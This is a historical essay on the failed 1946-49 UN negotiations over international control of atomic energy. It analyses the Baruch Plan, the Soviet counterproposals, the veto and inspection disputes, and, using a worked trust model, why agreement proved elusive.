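- never to use atomic weapons in any circumstances;
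- to prohibit making and storing them;
- to destroy all its atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect.

Any violation would be a most serious international crime against humanity. Within six months, each state would pass laws that severely punished violators.

A second Soviet resolution, on what would follow, proposed one committee to work on the exchange of scientific information and another to study ways of making states comply, including sanctions. Gromyko opposed any change to the veto. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who thought the Soviet proposals were only a few principles with some suggestions for organising the commission's work, and not a plan.

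Nogee's complaint is fair about control, because Gromyko offered no inspection scheme. But Gromyko was more precise than Baruch about disarmament. He set a deadline in months, while Baruch made disarmament depend on a condition that might take years to meet or never be met.

Gromyko also defended putting the ban before controls. He told the Security Council that governments must decide what control is for before they control anything, and that its only purpose could be to enforce a ban. But states could have agreed to the ban in a treaty and waited to carry it out until inspection was in place. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone had agreed on how to find hidden ones.

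His provision for punishment was weak too. Laws against private bomb-makers would be useful, but the main danger was that a government would build bombs secretly, and such a government was unlikely to prosecute itself. Gromyko addressed this on 31 July. *Atomic Energy Control*, a New Zealand press report, records him as saying that the Security Council could also take international action and, if necessary, impose sanctions. Since he insisted on keeping the veto there, the Council could have punished smaller states but not the Soviet Union or the United States.

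The table sets out when each party would have had to make its sacrifices.

| What is given up | By whom | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | United States | After the control system works | Within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Making bombs | Every state | United States stops after the control system works; other states may not start once the rules apply | As soon as the ban takes effect |
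| Sole control of uranium and thorium | Every state with deposits | Among the first steps | Not required |
| Plants that make bomb material | Every state that has them | By stages | Not required |
| Freedom from foreign inspectors | Every state | From the first surveys onwards | After the ban, if states agree on a method |
| Manufacturing knowledge | Mainly the United States | By stages, complete once the control system works | Not required; a committee would discuss exchanging science |
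| Veto over punishment | The five permanent members | When the treaty's penalties apply | Not required |

Each government wanted the other to take the first large risk. Baruch's sequence had the same drawback for Moscow as the one in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for a Soviet promise not to build a weapon the Soviet Union did not yet have, with no way to check whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. If the test of a fair offer is whether the side making it would accept it in the other's position, Gromyko's failed at least as clearly as Baruch's.

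Most of the commission preferred the American offer, and Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico announced their approval on the day Gromyko spoke. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) reported that Soviet newspapers had covered these endorsements and quoted most of Gromyko's speech, but had not yet described Baruch's proposal.

### Whether the veto mattered

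When a reporter asked Truman about the veto at a press conference on 20 June, he endorsed Baruch's proposals, "including all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library, 1946). The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked Baruch's position on the veto the same day. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, were also critical. Their objection depends on distinguishing three occasions on which a great power might want to say no.

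1. **Joining:** any state could refuse to sign the treaty, and nobody proposed to change this. The United States would use that freedom itself if it disliked the terms.
2. **Running the Authority:** the treaty could give inspectors and managers their powers and let the Authority decide by majority. A state that had accepted those rules would have no veto over daily work, whatever happened in the Security Council.
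3. **Punishing a violator:** here the Charter's veto did apply. But if a great power seized a plant or built bombs, the treaty would have collapsed. The other states would be free to rearm or fight, and they would not need the Council's permission to defend themselves.

On this view, removing the veto added little to what other states could do about a Soviet violation, because punishing a great power by force would mean a major war with or without a legal vote. But it gave Moscow a reason to reject the whole plan, because the Soviet Union had few friends on the Council and valued its veto as protection against the majority.

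Baruch argued in June that nobody would trust a bare promise, because nations had tried "simple renunciation" before and it had failed. *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from late July, says the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, gave examples. States had agreed not to poison wells or fire dum-dum bullets, and thirty countries had signed a protocol in 1925 against gas and germ warfare. The major powers still researched those weapons and kept large stocks of them.

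The 1925 protocol is a more mixed example than van Kleffens allowed. Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the major powers largely refrained from using the weapons it covered in the Second World War. But both sides had gas, and fear of retaliation probably explains much of that restraint. Gromyko's plan would have destroyed the world's only atomic stockpile, so a government that cheated successfully would not have had to fear retaliation in kind. Gromyko said in 1948 that the possibility of cheating could be raised against any treaty. That is true, but a state usually survives another's breach of a trade agreement, while a few hidden atomic bombs might decide a war.

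Van Kleffens's examples make a good case for inspection and for agreeing on consequences in advance, but they don't show that the Council had to vote on those consequences without a veto. A treaty could instead have released every other member from its obligations after a serious violation and committed members to help any state the violator attacked.

An earlier note by Hancock suggests a better reason for fixed penalties than speed. On 5 April, after a discussion with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home, he wrote that the democracies had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war and had still not prepared. He thought that attacking with atomic bombs because some foreign nation had broken the rules would severely strain "the moral fibre of America", and he called this the crux of the issue. Penalties agreed in advance might have strengthened a reluctant government's resolve and helped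 it persuade its public, which would also have made the threat more believable to a potential violator. But signing a treaty could not force Americans to fight, and Lippmann's point about war would still apply.

The rule would have bound the United States too, since it also had a veto. This was formally an important concession by the only state with atomic weapons. But the Americans could expect a friendly majority and the Russians could not, so the rule would have carried very different risks for the two governments.

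### Wallace's criticism of the stages

Wallace (1946) raised a more serious objection to the order in which each side would act in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman dated 23 July. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb, long-range bombers and bases within a thousand miles of their coasts, and the United States did not. He thought the Russians held only two cards in the negotiations: American ignorance of how far their atomic research had advanced and of their uranium and thorium. In his view, the United States wanted to see both cards immediately and then decide whether to continue the game.

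Wallace wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", so the Russians would know in advance what they would receive and when. *Wallace Again*, a newspaper summary, adds that he favoured seeking an accord even though Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up. His department published the letter in mid-September, when it seemed likely to leak. Truman, already in difficulty over a speech Wallace had given on Russia, demanded his resignation on 20 September.

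Baruch met Wallace, but they did not settle their differences. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reports that at a news conference on 2 October, Baruch accused Wallace of creating "confusion and division among our people" by refusing to correct his errors. Notes to the *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* record that Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had caused the deadlock.

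Baruch had some grounds for complaint. He had said in June that the charter should set the stages, or at least how to move between them, so the United States was not asking to make every later decision as it pleased. The surveys would also have covered American territory, and the technical case for starting with uranium still held.

But these points do not answer Wallace's complaint about what each side would have lost if the process had stopped early. A uranium survey cannot be undone, so if the Americans had halted after the first stage, they would have kept their bombs and known where Soviet ore lay. The Russians would have learned about ore in Colorado, but that knowledge was much less useful to them because they had no means of bombing it. An inspected halt to American production of bomb material would have been a comparable concession, but Baruch never proposed such an exchange to the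 commission. Wu calls the UNAEC's treatment of the stages inconclusive, so the delegates did not resolve the question Wallace thought most important.

### The talks from July to November

The Americans expanded on Baruch's speech in three memoranda in July. That month Gromyko told the committee responsible for the control plan that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty, that its importance had been exaggerated, and that the real basis of control was co-operation between nations. Baruch answered the objection about sovereignty in October, saying that every treaty reduces a state's freedom somewhat and that governments sign treaties voluntarily because they expect to gain from them.

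With the main committee deadlocked, the delegates turned to a Scientific and Technical Committee, which set politics aside and asked only whether control could work. On 2 October it reported that the available scientific facts gave no basis for supposing that control was technically impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion "hypothetical and conditional" because the information, most of it American, was limited and incomplete. The committee did depend heavily on published American reports, but its conclusion was the most the two sides agreed on in 1946.

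According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, later that month that his government had no interest in Baruch's proposals. It wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that even an American halt in bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. One conversation is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the Americans never tested it by offering a halt.

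On 29 October Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, took the dispute to the General Assembly. He attacked the Baruch Plan as an attempt to keep the American monopoly, and warned that if one side used atomic bombs, the other might respond with atomic bombs and something more. He also proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as a first objective. Baruch's supporters could object that this made atomic control, already a hard problem, part of the larger problem of general disarmament.

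In late November and early December, however, Molotov accepted that international inspectors should check both disarmament and the atomic ban. He also said that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the control bodies, so no great power could use it to stop an inspection. This removed one possible dispute over the veto but left the one over punishment. The concession was limited, because Molotov wanted the control bodies to work within the framework of the Security Council and did not say how freely inspectors could search. The General Assembly's disarmament resolution of 14 December called for international control and inspection and for the prohibition of atomic weapons. It left open whether control or prohibition should come first, and each side later cited it in support of its own view.

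### The vote of 30 December

By then Baruch was pressing for a decision. On 13 November the UNAEC had resolved to send the Security Council a report by the end of the year, and on 5 December he submitted findings and recommendations based on the American plan. Gromyko (1946) forwarded the text to Moscow eleven days later in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. The timing was unfortunate, since Molotov had only just accepted inspection in principle and nobody had yet found out what he meant. But the talks had lasted six months, and Baruch could reasonably suspect that vague concessions were a way to prolong them.

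On 27 December the Soviet member told the drafting committee that his delegation was no longer taking part in the discussion of the text, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). The commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko had renewed his demand for an early ban that morning, according to a news story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The majority put the ban in a single treaty that would also set up the controls. They agreed that the Authority need not own mines or ore still in the ground, as Baruch had wanted.

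This vote took place in the UNAEC, though some accounts place it in the Security Council and others misdate it to 31 December, when the commission sent the report to the Council. The UNAEC could only make recommendations, so the Soviet Union had nothing to veto, and the vote put none of the plan into effect.

Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result of the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The vote is some evidence of fairness, because states such as Egypt and Mexico, which had no bombs and could expect to suffer from an atomic war, preferred the American terms. But they would not have had to open a closed country while a rival stayed armed. Their votes show that the plan appealed to bystanders and allies. Baruch resigned within days, saying that the regular American delegate should now argue the case in the Security Council.

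### From 1947 to 1949

The Security Council debated the report but did not agree on it, and sent the matter back to the UNAEC in March 1947. Gromyko called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", since they would let the Authority interfere in a country's economy. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a press account of his speech on 5 March, reports that he still wanted stocks destroyed and production stopped before a control treaty was concluded. The Soviet delegation submitted twelve amendments to the first report, one of which challenged the Authority's right to do research on atomic weapons. The commission did not accept the amendments.

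On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union finally proposed a control scheme, though it still wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first. States would keep their own mines and plants. An international commission within the framework of the Security Council would inspect them periodically, check their accounts and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation. It could make recommendations to governments and to the Council.

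The 1947 Soviet proposal went considerably further than Gromyko's position of the year before, but it was close to the system of national plants and visiting inspectors that Lilienthal's board had rejected. Periodic visits would leave time to divert material between them, and inspectors would need grounds for suspicion before they could look for a hidden plant. If they found a violation by a permanent member of the Security Council, they could only report it to the Council, where that member had a veto. Most of the commission judged the scheme inadequate. Delegates asked questions such as how frequent the visits could be and what would count as suspicion, but the answers did not bring the two sides together.

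Meanwhile the majority was working out its own plan in more detail. Its second report, of September 1947, addressed the fear that the Authority would become a power in its own right. The Authority would own bomb material and dangerous plants only "in the sense of a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly". The treaty would limit how it could dispose of them and set out how to spread plants and stocks among countries, which the majority thought too important to world security to leave to the Authority. These limits came closer to Burke's idea of an accountable trustee than anything Truman had said about a sacred trust. Moscow was not satisfied, because it objected to the trustee itself. The Soviet delegate voted against the second report, and only Poland abstained.

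The Security Council, busy with Palestine and Kashmir, never took up the second report separately. In May 1948 the UNAEC reported an impasse and asked to suspend its work. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), on 22 June, the Ukrainian delegate objected to suspension, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. That autumn the Soviet government dropped its demand that the ban come first and proposed separate conventions on the ban and on control, to take effect at the same time. This met the American objection about order, but not those about ownership and the strength of inspection. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and asked the negotiators to keep trying.

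The United States and the Soviet Union were still repeating their main arguments in 1949. According to UN General Assembly records, the American delegate complained that his Soviet counterpart had again quoted the covering letter to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* out of context. He called the Soviet proposal a ban without effective enforcement. In November the Assembly agreed to suspend the UNAEC's work. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb three months earlier, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up.

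## Why the negotiations failed

The members of the UNAEC argued for more than three years about ownership, inspection, the veto and the order of the stages. Better terms on these points could have helped only if the American and Soviet governments were both willing to accept some form of control, and historians disagree about whether they were. Chace (1996) wrote in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded, and he blamed the failure on the growing confrontation of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". If they are right, the negotiators could have removed any one obstacle and the others would still have prevented an agreement.

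### Stalin's intentions

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch addressed the UNAEC. He might still have accepted international control, because a government can build a weapon as insurance and be willing to give it up in a deal. The Americans were also making bombs while they offered to give them up. Stalin's cables to Molotov in late 1946 are better evidence of what he would have accepted. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained them from a Moscow archive, and David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, interpreted them in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020).

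The cables help explain why Molotov accepted international inspectors that autumn. On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the bomb programme, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov cabled on 7 November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for saying nothing about control, and he suggested adding a call for permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. He asked only that atomic inspection be kept separate from inspection of other arms cuts, because atomic inspection would be permanent and the other kind temporary.

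Molotov's concession therefore began largely as an answer to bad publicity. It may still have had some value, and Stalin's remark about permanence suggests that he had thought a little about how inspection would work. But the two men were choosing words for a debate in New York, and those words are weak evidence of what Stalin would have done if the Americans had offered better terms. Holloway concludes that they paid careful attention to the talks without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. In his view, Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan and present a coherent alternative. The Soviet line had changed little two years later. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes a draft directive of November 1948 on proposed production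 quotas, in which the Soviet position was that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

Gromyko gave the most direct testimony. He said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. His opinion carries weight because he had negotiated for Stalin, but he was recalling events from forty years earlier, and his son published the recollection in 2009. Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was Stalin's reasoning, he refused partly because of what he expected of the Americans, and a more convincing American offer might have mattered.

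Stalin's behaviour in the first weeks after Hiroshima suggests that he saw the bomb mainly as a way to put pressure on him. During the foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945, he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania's pro-Soviet government and to demand a Soviet trusteeship over Tripolitania, in Libya. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, concludes from their correspondence that Stalin thought toughness was the best way to devalue the American bomb. Meanwhile, Stalin was friendly to American visitors in Moscow. He told a group of congressmen that his overriding task was reconstruction and that he would like a six-billion-dollar loan (Resis, *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*). He told Senator Claude Pepper that his people were too tired to make war on anybody.

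Stalin may well have meant all of this. A government can want peace and American credit and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its mines. He may also have thought he had little to lose without an agreement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. For him, the main benefit of international control was ending the American monopoly, which he expected his own scientists to do anyway.

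The Carnegie Endowment (2005) overstates how close Stalin was to having his own bomb when he rejected the Baruch Plan. In 1946, Soviet engineers were still struggling to build a first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. But to refuse the plan, Stalin only needed to be confident that he would eventually get a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment also holds that the Soviets demanded American disarmament first because they knew the Americans would refuse. If so, critics of Gromyko's proposal were right to doubt that it was a serious attempt to reach agreement.

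This evidence makes it likely that Stalin would have rejected any plan that stopped his programme before he had a bomb. It is a weaker guide to how he would have answered an offer such as Stimson's, which would have given him a say over American bombs, because no American government ever made him that offer.

### The sincerity of the American offer

Lilienthal's consultants were evidently sincere, and Truman adopted most of their plan, but it is doubtful that his government was looking for terms Moscow could accept. According to OSTI, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest of the proposal, including the stages. Like Bush, they thought the country needed the bomb to offset the larger Soviet forces.

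The United States went on making atomic bombs throughout the talks. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans should be free to do so during most of the transition to international control. American forces also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They exploded the first over a fleet of target ships on 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, and the second under water on 25 July.

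The Bikini tests are poor evidence that Baruch's offer was a fraud. The government had planned them before it had any detailed plan for control. Resis cites a report of 12 February by George Kennan, then a diplomat in Moscow, that he had delivered an invitation for Soviet representatives to watch the next American test. Lilienthal's board began its continuous meetings almost two weeks later. The tests were also consistent with a plan under which the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked.

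A government trying to persuade a suspicious rival that it wanted to abolish the weapon could have postponed the naval tests. The United States used two bombs to learn how the weapon would perform in a naval war, although it had only nine in stock at the end of 1946. Even the invitation to observe the tests could have seemed to the Soviet government either a disclosure of the bomb's effects or a demonstration of what the United States could do to an enemy's ships.

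American negotiators also wanted Moscow to take the blame if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that public discussion of control had raised hopes of an agreement, and disappointed voters might have turned against the administration. This concern does not by itself prove bad faith, since a negotiator who hopes to succeed may still prepare for failure. But two of their other findings strengthen the case for it. The administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of 1946, and Baruch's team would support only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, rejecting control altogether once it could not get one.

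Later American conduct is a further reason for caution about public offers of inspection. In the online appendix to their study of arms control, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and leave it the "moral high ground". In 1964, for example, the Americans publicly proposed to freeze both sides' missile and bomber forces under inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman, a senior official later said that such inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. These cases show that a government can gain by proposing inspection without wanting it, though they don't show what Baruch was thinking in 1946.

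Many American officials also had little reason to hurry. They believed that the bomb protected Europe and gave them diplomatic leverage, and they expected to keep the monopoly for years. In 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Those who believed the Soviets were so far behind thought a failed negotiation would do the United States very little harm. Stalin thought much the same about his own country, and both governments probably underestimated how much an arms race would harm them.

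### Spies, Iran and Baruch

Compromise became harder in early 1946, partly because the public learned in February that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been collecting atomic information. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress the effect on Truman in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). In the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their argument, he was at first willing to consider cooperation but discovered that pursuing it would be political suicide, especially after the spying became known. Other historians think espionage influenced American policy less, but it did at least strengthen the members of Congress who opposed sharing any information.

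Soviet troops meanwhile stayed in northern Iran past the agreed March deadline for their withdrawal, and Iran complained to the UN Security Council. Resis cites the American ambassador's record of an April conversation in which Stalin complained bitterly that the United States had refused to let the Council delay its hearing. Stalin said the two countries should try to settle such disputes before they reached a public session that would embarrass one of them. He had thus seen how a hostile majority could use the Council against him two months before Baruch proposed to remove the veto over punishment. Moscow announced that its troops had left in May, but on 6 June an American diplomat in the region reported that Soviet soldiers had apparently stayed behind in Azerbaijani uniforms or civilian clothes. An American who had read that report before Baruch spoke on 14 June would have had good reason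 to demand more than a Soviet signature on a treaty.

American domestic politics also made agreement harder. Until August 1946, Congress was debating whether soldiers or civilians should run the atomic programme at home. Conservatives who favoured military control tended to join the military in opposing international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that American scientists spent far more energy that year on winning civilian control than on analysing their government's plans for international control. That may help explain why so few of them questioned the order of the stages.

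Baruch made the talks worse. He appointed friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, and Truman soon regretted choosing him. He told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he left himself little room to compromise on it. A more flexible negotiator would probably still have failed, because Gromyko objected to far more than the change to the veto. Acheson would have dropped the quarrel over punishment, but he would have presented the same international ownership, the same early survey of Soviet uranium and the same undated American concessions.

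Stalin's personality probably mattered more than Baruch's, because Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy himself and left his diplomats little freedom. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. But they would still have faced the problem of letting foreign inspectors into a country that the United States could bomb.

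### Why inspection was dangerous to the side it reassured least

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the fear of cheating, which is often blamed for the rarity of arms control, does not fully account for it. A state can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. If inspectors could detect any violation at once without learning anything else of military value, the inspecting state could respond just as it would have without a treaty. Until then, both states would save the cost of arming. In the paper's mathematical model, such a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, so arms control must be rare because something makes inspection itself dangerous.

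They call this danger the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons also learn where factories and bases are, how well the country defends them and what else is in short supply. The model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let *t* be the probability that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** *t* must be at least some minimum, *t*-min, so that the risk of detection deters the state that might arm.
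- **Security:** *t* can be no higher than some maximum, *t*-max. Beyond that point, the inspectors reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep its promise.

If the monitoring state's own spies and sensors cannot detect enough, an agreement is possible only when the least inspection that state needs to guard against cheating (*t*-min) is no greater than the most the other state can safely accept (*t*-max). Otherwise, no amount of inspection will satisfy both states, even if both would prefer a treaty that worked. The minimum rises when a state could arm quickly or gain a great deal by cheating, and the maximum falls when inspection exposes many other secrets. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot assure the other that it will not later exploit what its inspectors learn.

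Abolishing atomic weapons required states to be especially transparent. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none. A few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. The negotiators of 1946 were trying to reach zero, and they had no satellites to help them find a secret plant.

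The Soviet Union could also tolerate less inspection than a more open country. Coe and Vaynman compare open states with secretive ones. An open state has a free press and civilian-owned factories, so inspectors would reveal little that outsiders could not already find out. A secretive state's government conceals its economy, military and internal disputes, and the Soviet Union in 1946 was an extreme example.

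Zaidi and Dafoe apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to the talks of 1946, which Coe and Vaynman do not discuss. Inspectors who mapped Soviet mines and plants would have given the United States a list of targets when only it had atomic bombs and some Americans were calling for a preventive attack. Openness could also have weakened Stalin's hold on his people. Yet the American military needed the information about mines and plants, and without it, the Soviet test of 1949 took the military badly by surprise. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told the United States enough without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their state's existence.

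The Americans had recognised the problem by 1951, when a CIA estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, and the United States to gain more from incidental information about a closed country. In 1959 the Soviet government told the UN that it feared inspectors would gather information harmful to its security before disarmament was complete.

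The Atomic Development Authority might have avoided the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman note that states can use a third party that reports only whether each is complying. This works only if the states trust the third party to report honestly and keep everything else secret. Skobeltsyn thought that any organisation for atomic control would be "in reality, probably… American". His suspicion was reasonable. In the 1990s the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes and used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

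Negotiators have sometimes reduced the trade-off by inspecting less. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty settled for access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An equivalent in 1946 might have been to monitor only large plants that made bomb material. Such plants are few, slow and hard to disguise, but inspectors would still have needed to travel widely in the Soviet Union to find any that were undeclared.

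This explains better than Stalin's desire for a bomb why the Soviet proposal of June 1947 allowed so little inspection. Periodic visits would have limited what foreigners could learn. But a government secretly building a bomb would have proposed the same limits, so the proposal cannot show which motive mattered more to Stalin.

### A worked example of the trust each side needed

An example with invented numbers can show how the order of concessions affects an agreement. Suppose a rival values full international control at 100 and refusing the deal at 60. The leader, which already has the weapon, values control at 80 and refusing at 50. Both would be better off with control, but either might be betrayed midway, after making concessions that the other did not match. How bad betrayal would be depends on who concedes first.

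Call each side's *trust* the probability it assigns to the other carrying out the whole agreement. A side should accept if its average result from accepting is at least as good as refusing. The minimum trust is then:

(value of refusing − value if betrayed) ÷ (value of control − value if betrayed)

If the leader concedes late, the rival gets 0 if betrayed, so it needs trust of (60 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0), or 0.60. The leader would still have most of its weapons and would get 30 if betrayed, so it needs trust of only (50 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 0.40. The table gives the results for three orders of concessions.

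| Order of concessions | Rival's value if betrayed | Leader's value if betrayed | Trust the rival needs | Trust the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader concedes late | 0 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Leader concedes early | 40 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Matched steps | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If both sides have trust of 0.55, only matched steps work. The rival refuses if the leader concedes late, because it expects 55 from accepting and can get 60 by refusing. The leader refuses to concede early, because it expects 48.5 from doing so and can keep 50 by refusing. With matched steps, the rival expects 64 and the leader 53, so both accept, and an agreement at this level of trust fails only because someone proposed the wrong order of concessions.

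If each side's trust in the other is 0.45, none of the three orders of concessions works. Matched steps would give the rival an expected payoff of 56 and the leader 47, and each would do better by refusing. Reordering these concessions cannot help until the two sides trust each other more or have less to lose from betrayal.

The Baruch Plan resembles the case where the leader concedes late, and Gromyko's proposal resembles the case where it concedes early. Wallace's request for a definite sequence was a step towards matched concessions. The same arithmetic can represent the other obstacles, such as Stalin's desire for a bomb. If that desire made refusing worth 95 to him, he would have needed trust of 0.94 even with matched concessions. If it made refusing worth more than 100, no amount of trust would have been enough.

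Because of the transparency-security trade-off, stricter inspection of the rival can persuade the leader to cooperate but make the rival refuse. Suppose the rival's trust is 0.55 and the leader's is 0.45, so matched steps fail because the leader trusts too little. Stricter inspection raises the leader's trust to 0.55. But it also gives the leader a list of targets, so the rival's value if betrayed falls from 20 to 0. The rival now needs trust of 0.60 and refuses.

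### Where the historians disagree

Much of the historians' disagreement is about how highly each side valued the bomb and what risks it would accept. Holloway and Gromyko suggest that Stalin valued his own bomb too highly to give it up for anything the Americans could offer. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most detailed and reliable account, gives more attention to the value American leaders placed on their monopoly. Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) argues that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. Larry Gerber's *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982) links the American plan to a wider hope for a world order on American lines, which Soviet leaders had reasons to resist whoever presented it.

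Craig and Radchenko trace the loss of trust further back. Skorobogatov, who reviewed their book, writes that they find the first signs of the split in August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the bomb project secret from the Soviet Union. According to Times Higher Education's review, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they show enormous obstacles to agreement but are perhaps reluctant to call the outcome inevitable. They are thus more cautious than Chace about calling 1946 a lost opportunity, and slightly less definite than Zaidi and Dafoe about whether failure was inevitable.

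Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with a junior position in the world, two countries roughly equal in both atomic and conventional forces, or leaders who worried far more about the distant future. Their reading is the most convincing of these, because the evidence for Stalin's determination, American reluctance and the danger of inspection is independent enough that if one were wrong, the other two would still hold. They acknowledge that the episode is a single case, and that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy.

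Neither government ever offered matched steps, so no archive can show how the other would have responded. Historians can say with some confidence that the offers of 1946 had little chance of success, but they can be less sure that every possible offer would have failed.

### Whether the United States still owed a better offer

If Stalin would have refused any proposal, the United States could not have owed the world an agreement, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. It could still have owed a reasonable offer, since making one did not require Stalin's consent.

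American officials also had to decide without Stalin's cables or Gromyko's recollections, which historians now have. They had good reason to be pessimistic after seeing Soviet spying and conduct in Iran, but several of them had argued in 1945 that an agreement was possible. A person who thinks a rescue will probably fail may still have to attempt it if many lives are at risk and the attempt requires little sacrifice. The question is therefore how much the United States would have had to give up to make a better offer.

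A state that makes a conditional offer loses little if its rival refuses. In the worked example, the leader that offers matched steps and meets a refusal still has its 50. In practice, an offer would have carried some further risks. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that negotiation could weaken American leverage while it lasted, reveal the secret purchases of uranium or show how few bombs the country had. Truman might also have suffered serious political damage at home. These were good reasons to design an offer carefully and to hold back some details until Moscow had accepted its outline. Only the danger to Truman's career was a reason to make no better offer at all, and that is a weaker excuse for the country than for him.

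A harder objection is that Stalin might have accepted a fairer offer and then cheated. American citizens would have borne that risk, and their government had a duty to protect them. This is a decisive reason to reject terms such as Gromyko's, but a much weaker reason to reject an exchange in which each side gave up a little and could stop if the other did not follow. In the example, if smaller steps raised each side's payoff from being betrayed to 30, the rival would need trust of only 0.43 and the leader 0.40. Governments with trust of 0.45 could then begin.

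A better offer would have been valuable even if Stalin had rejected it. Other countries had no bombs and no means of stopping an arms race, and they had a strong interest in knowing whether one was avoidable. Because Baruch's terms were lopsided, they could learn little from Stalin's refusal about whether he would have accepted fair ones. After the talks had failed, Oppenheimer (1948) drew a related conclusion in *International Control of Atomic Energy*. He wrote that Americans had to work out what the failure meant for their future conduct, and that this required insight into both Soviet policy and "our own political processes".

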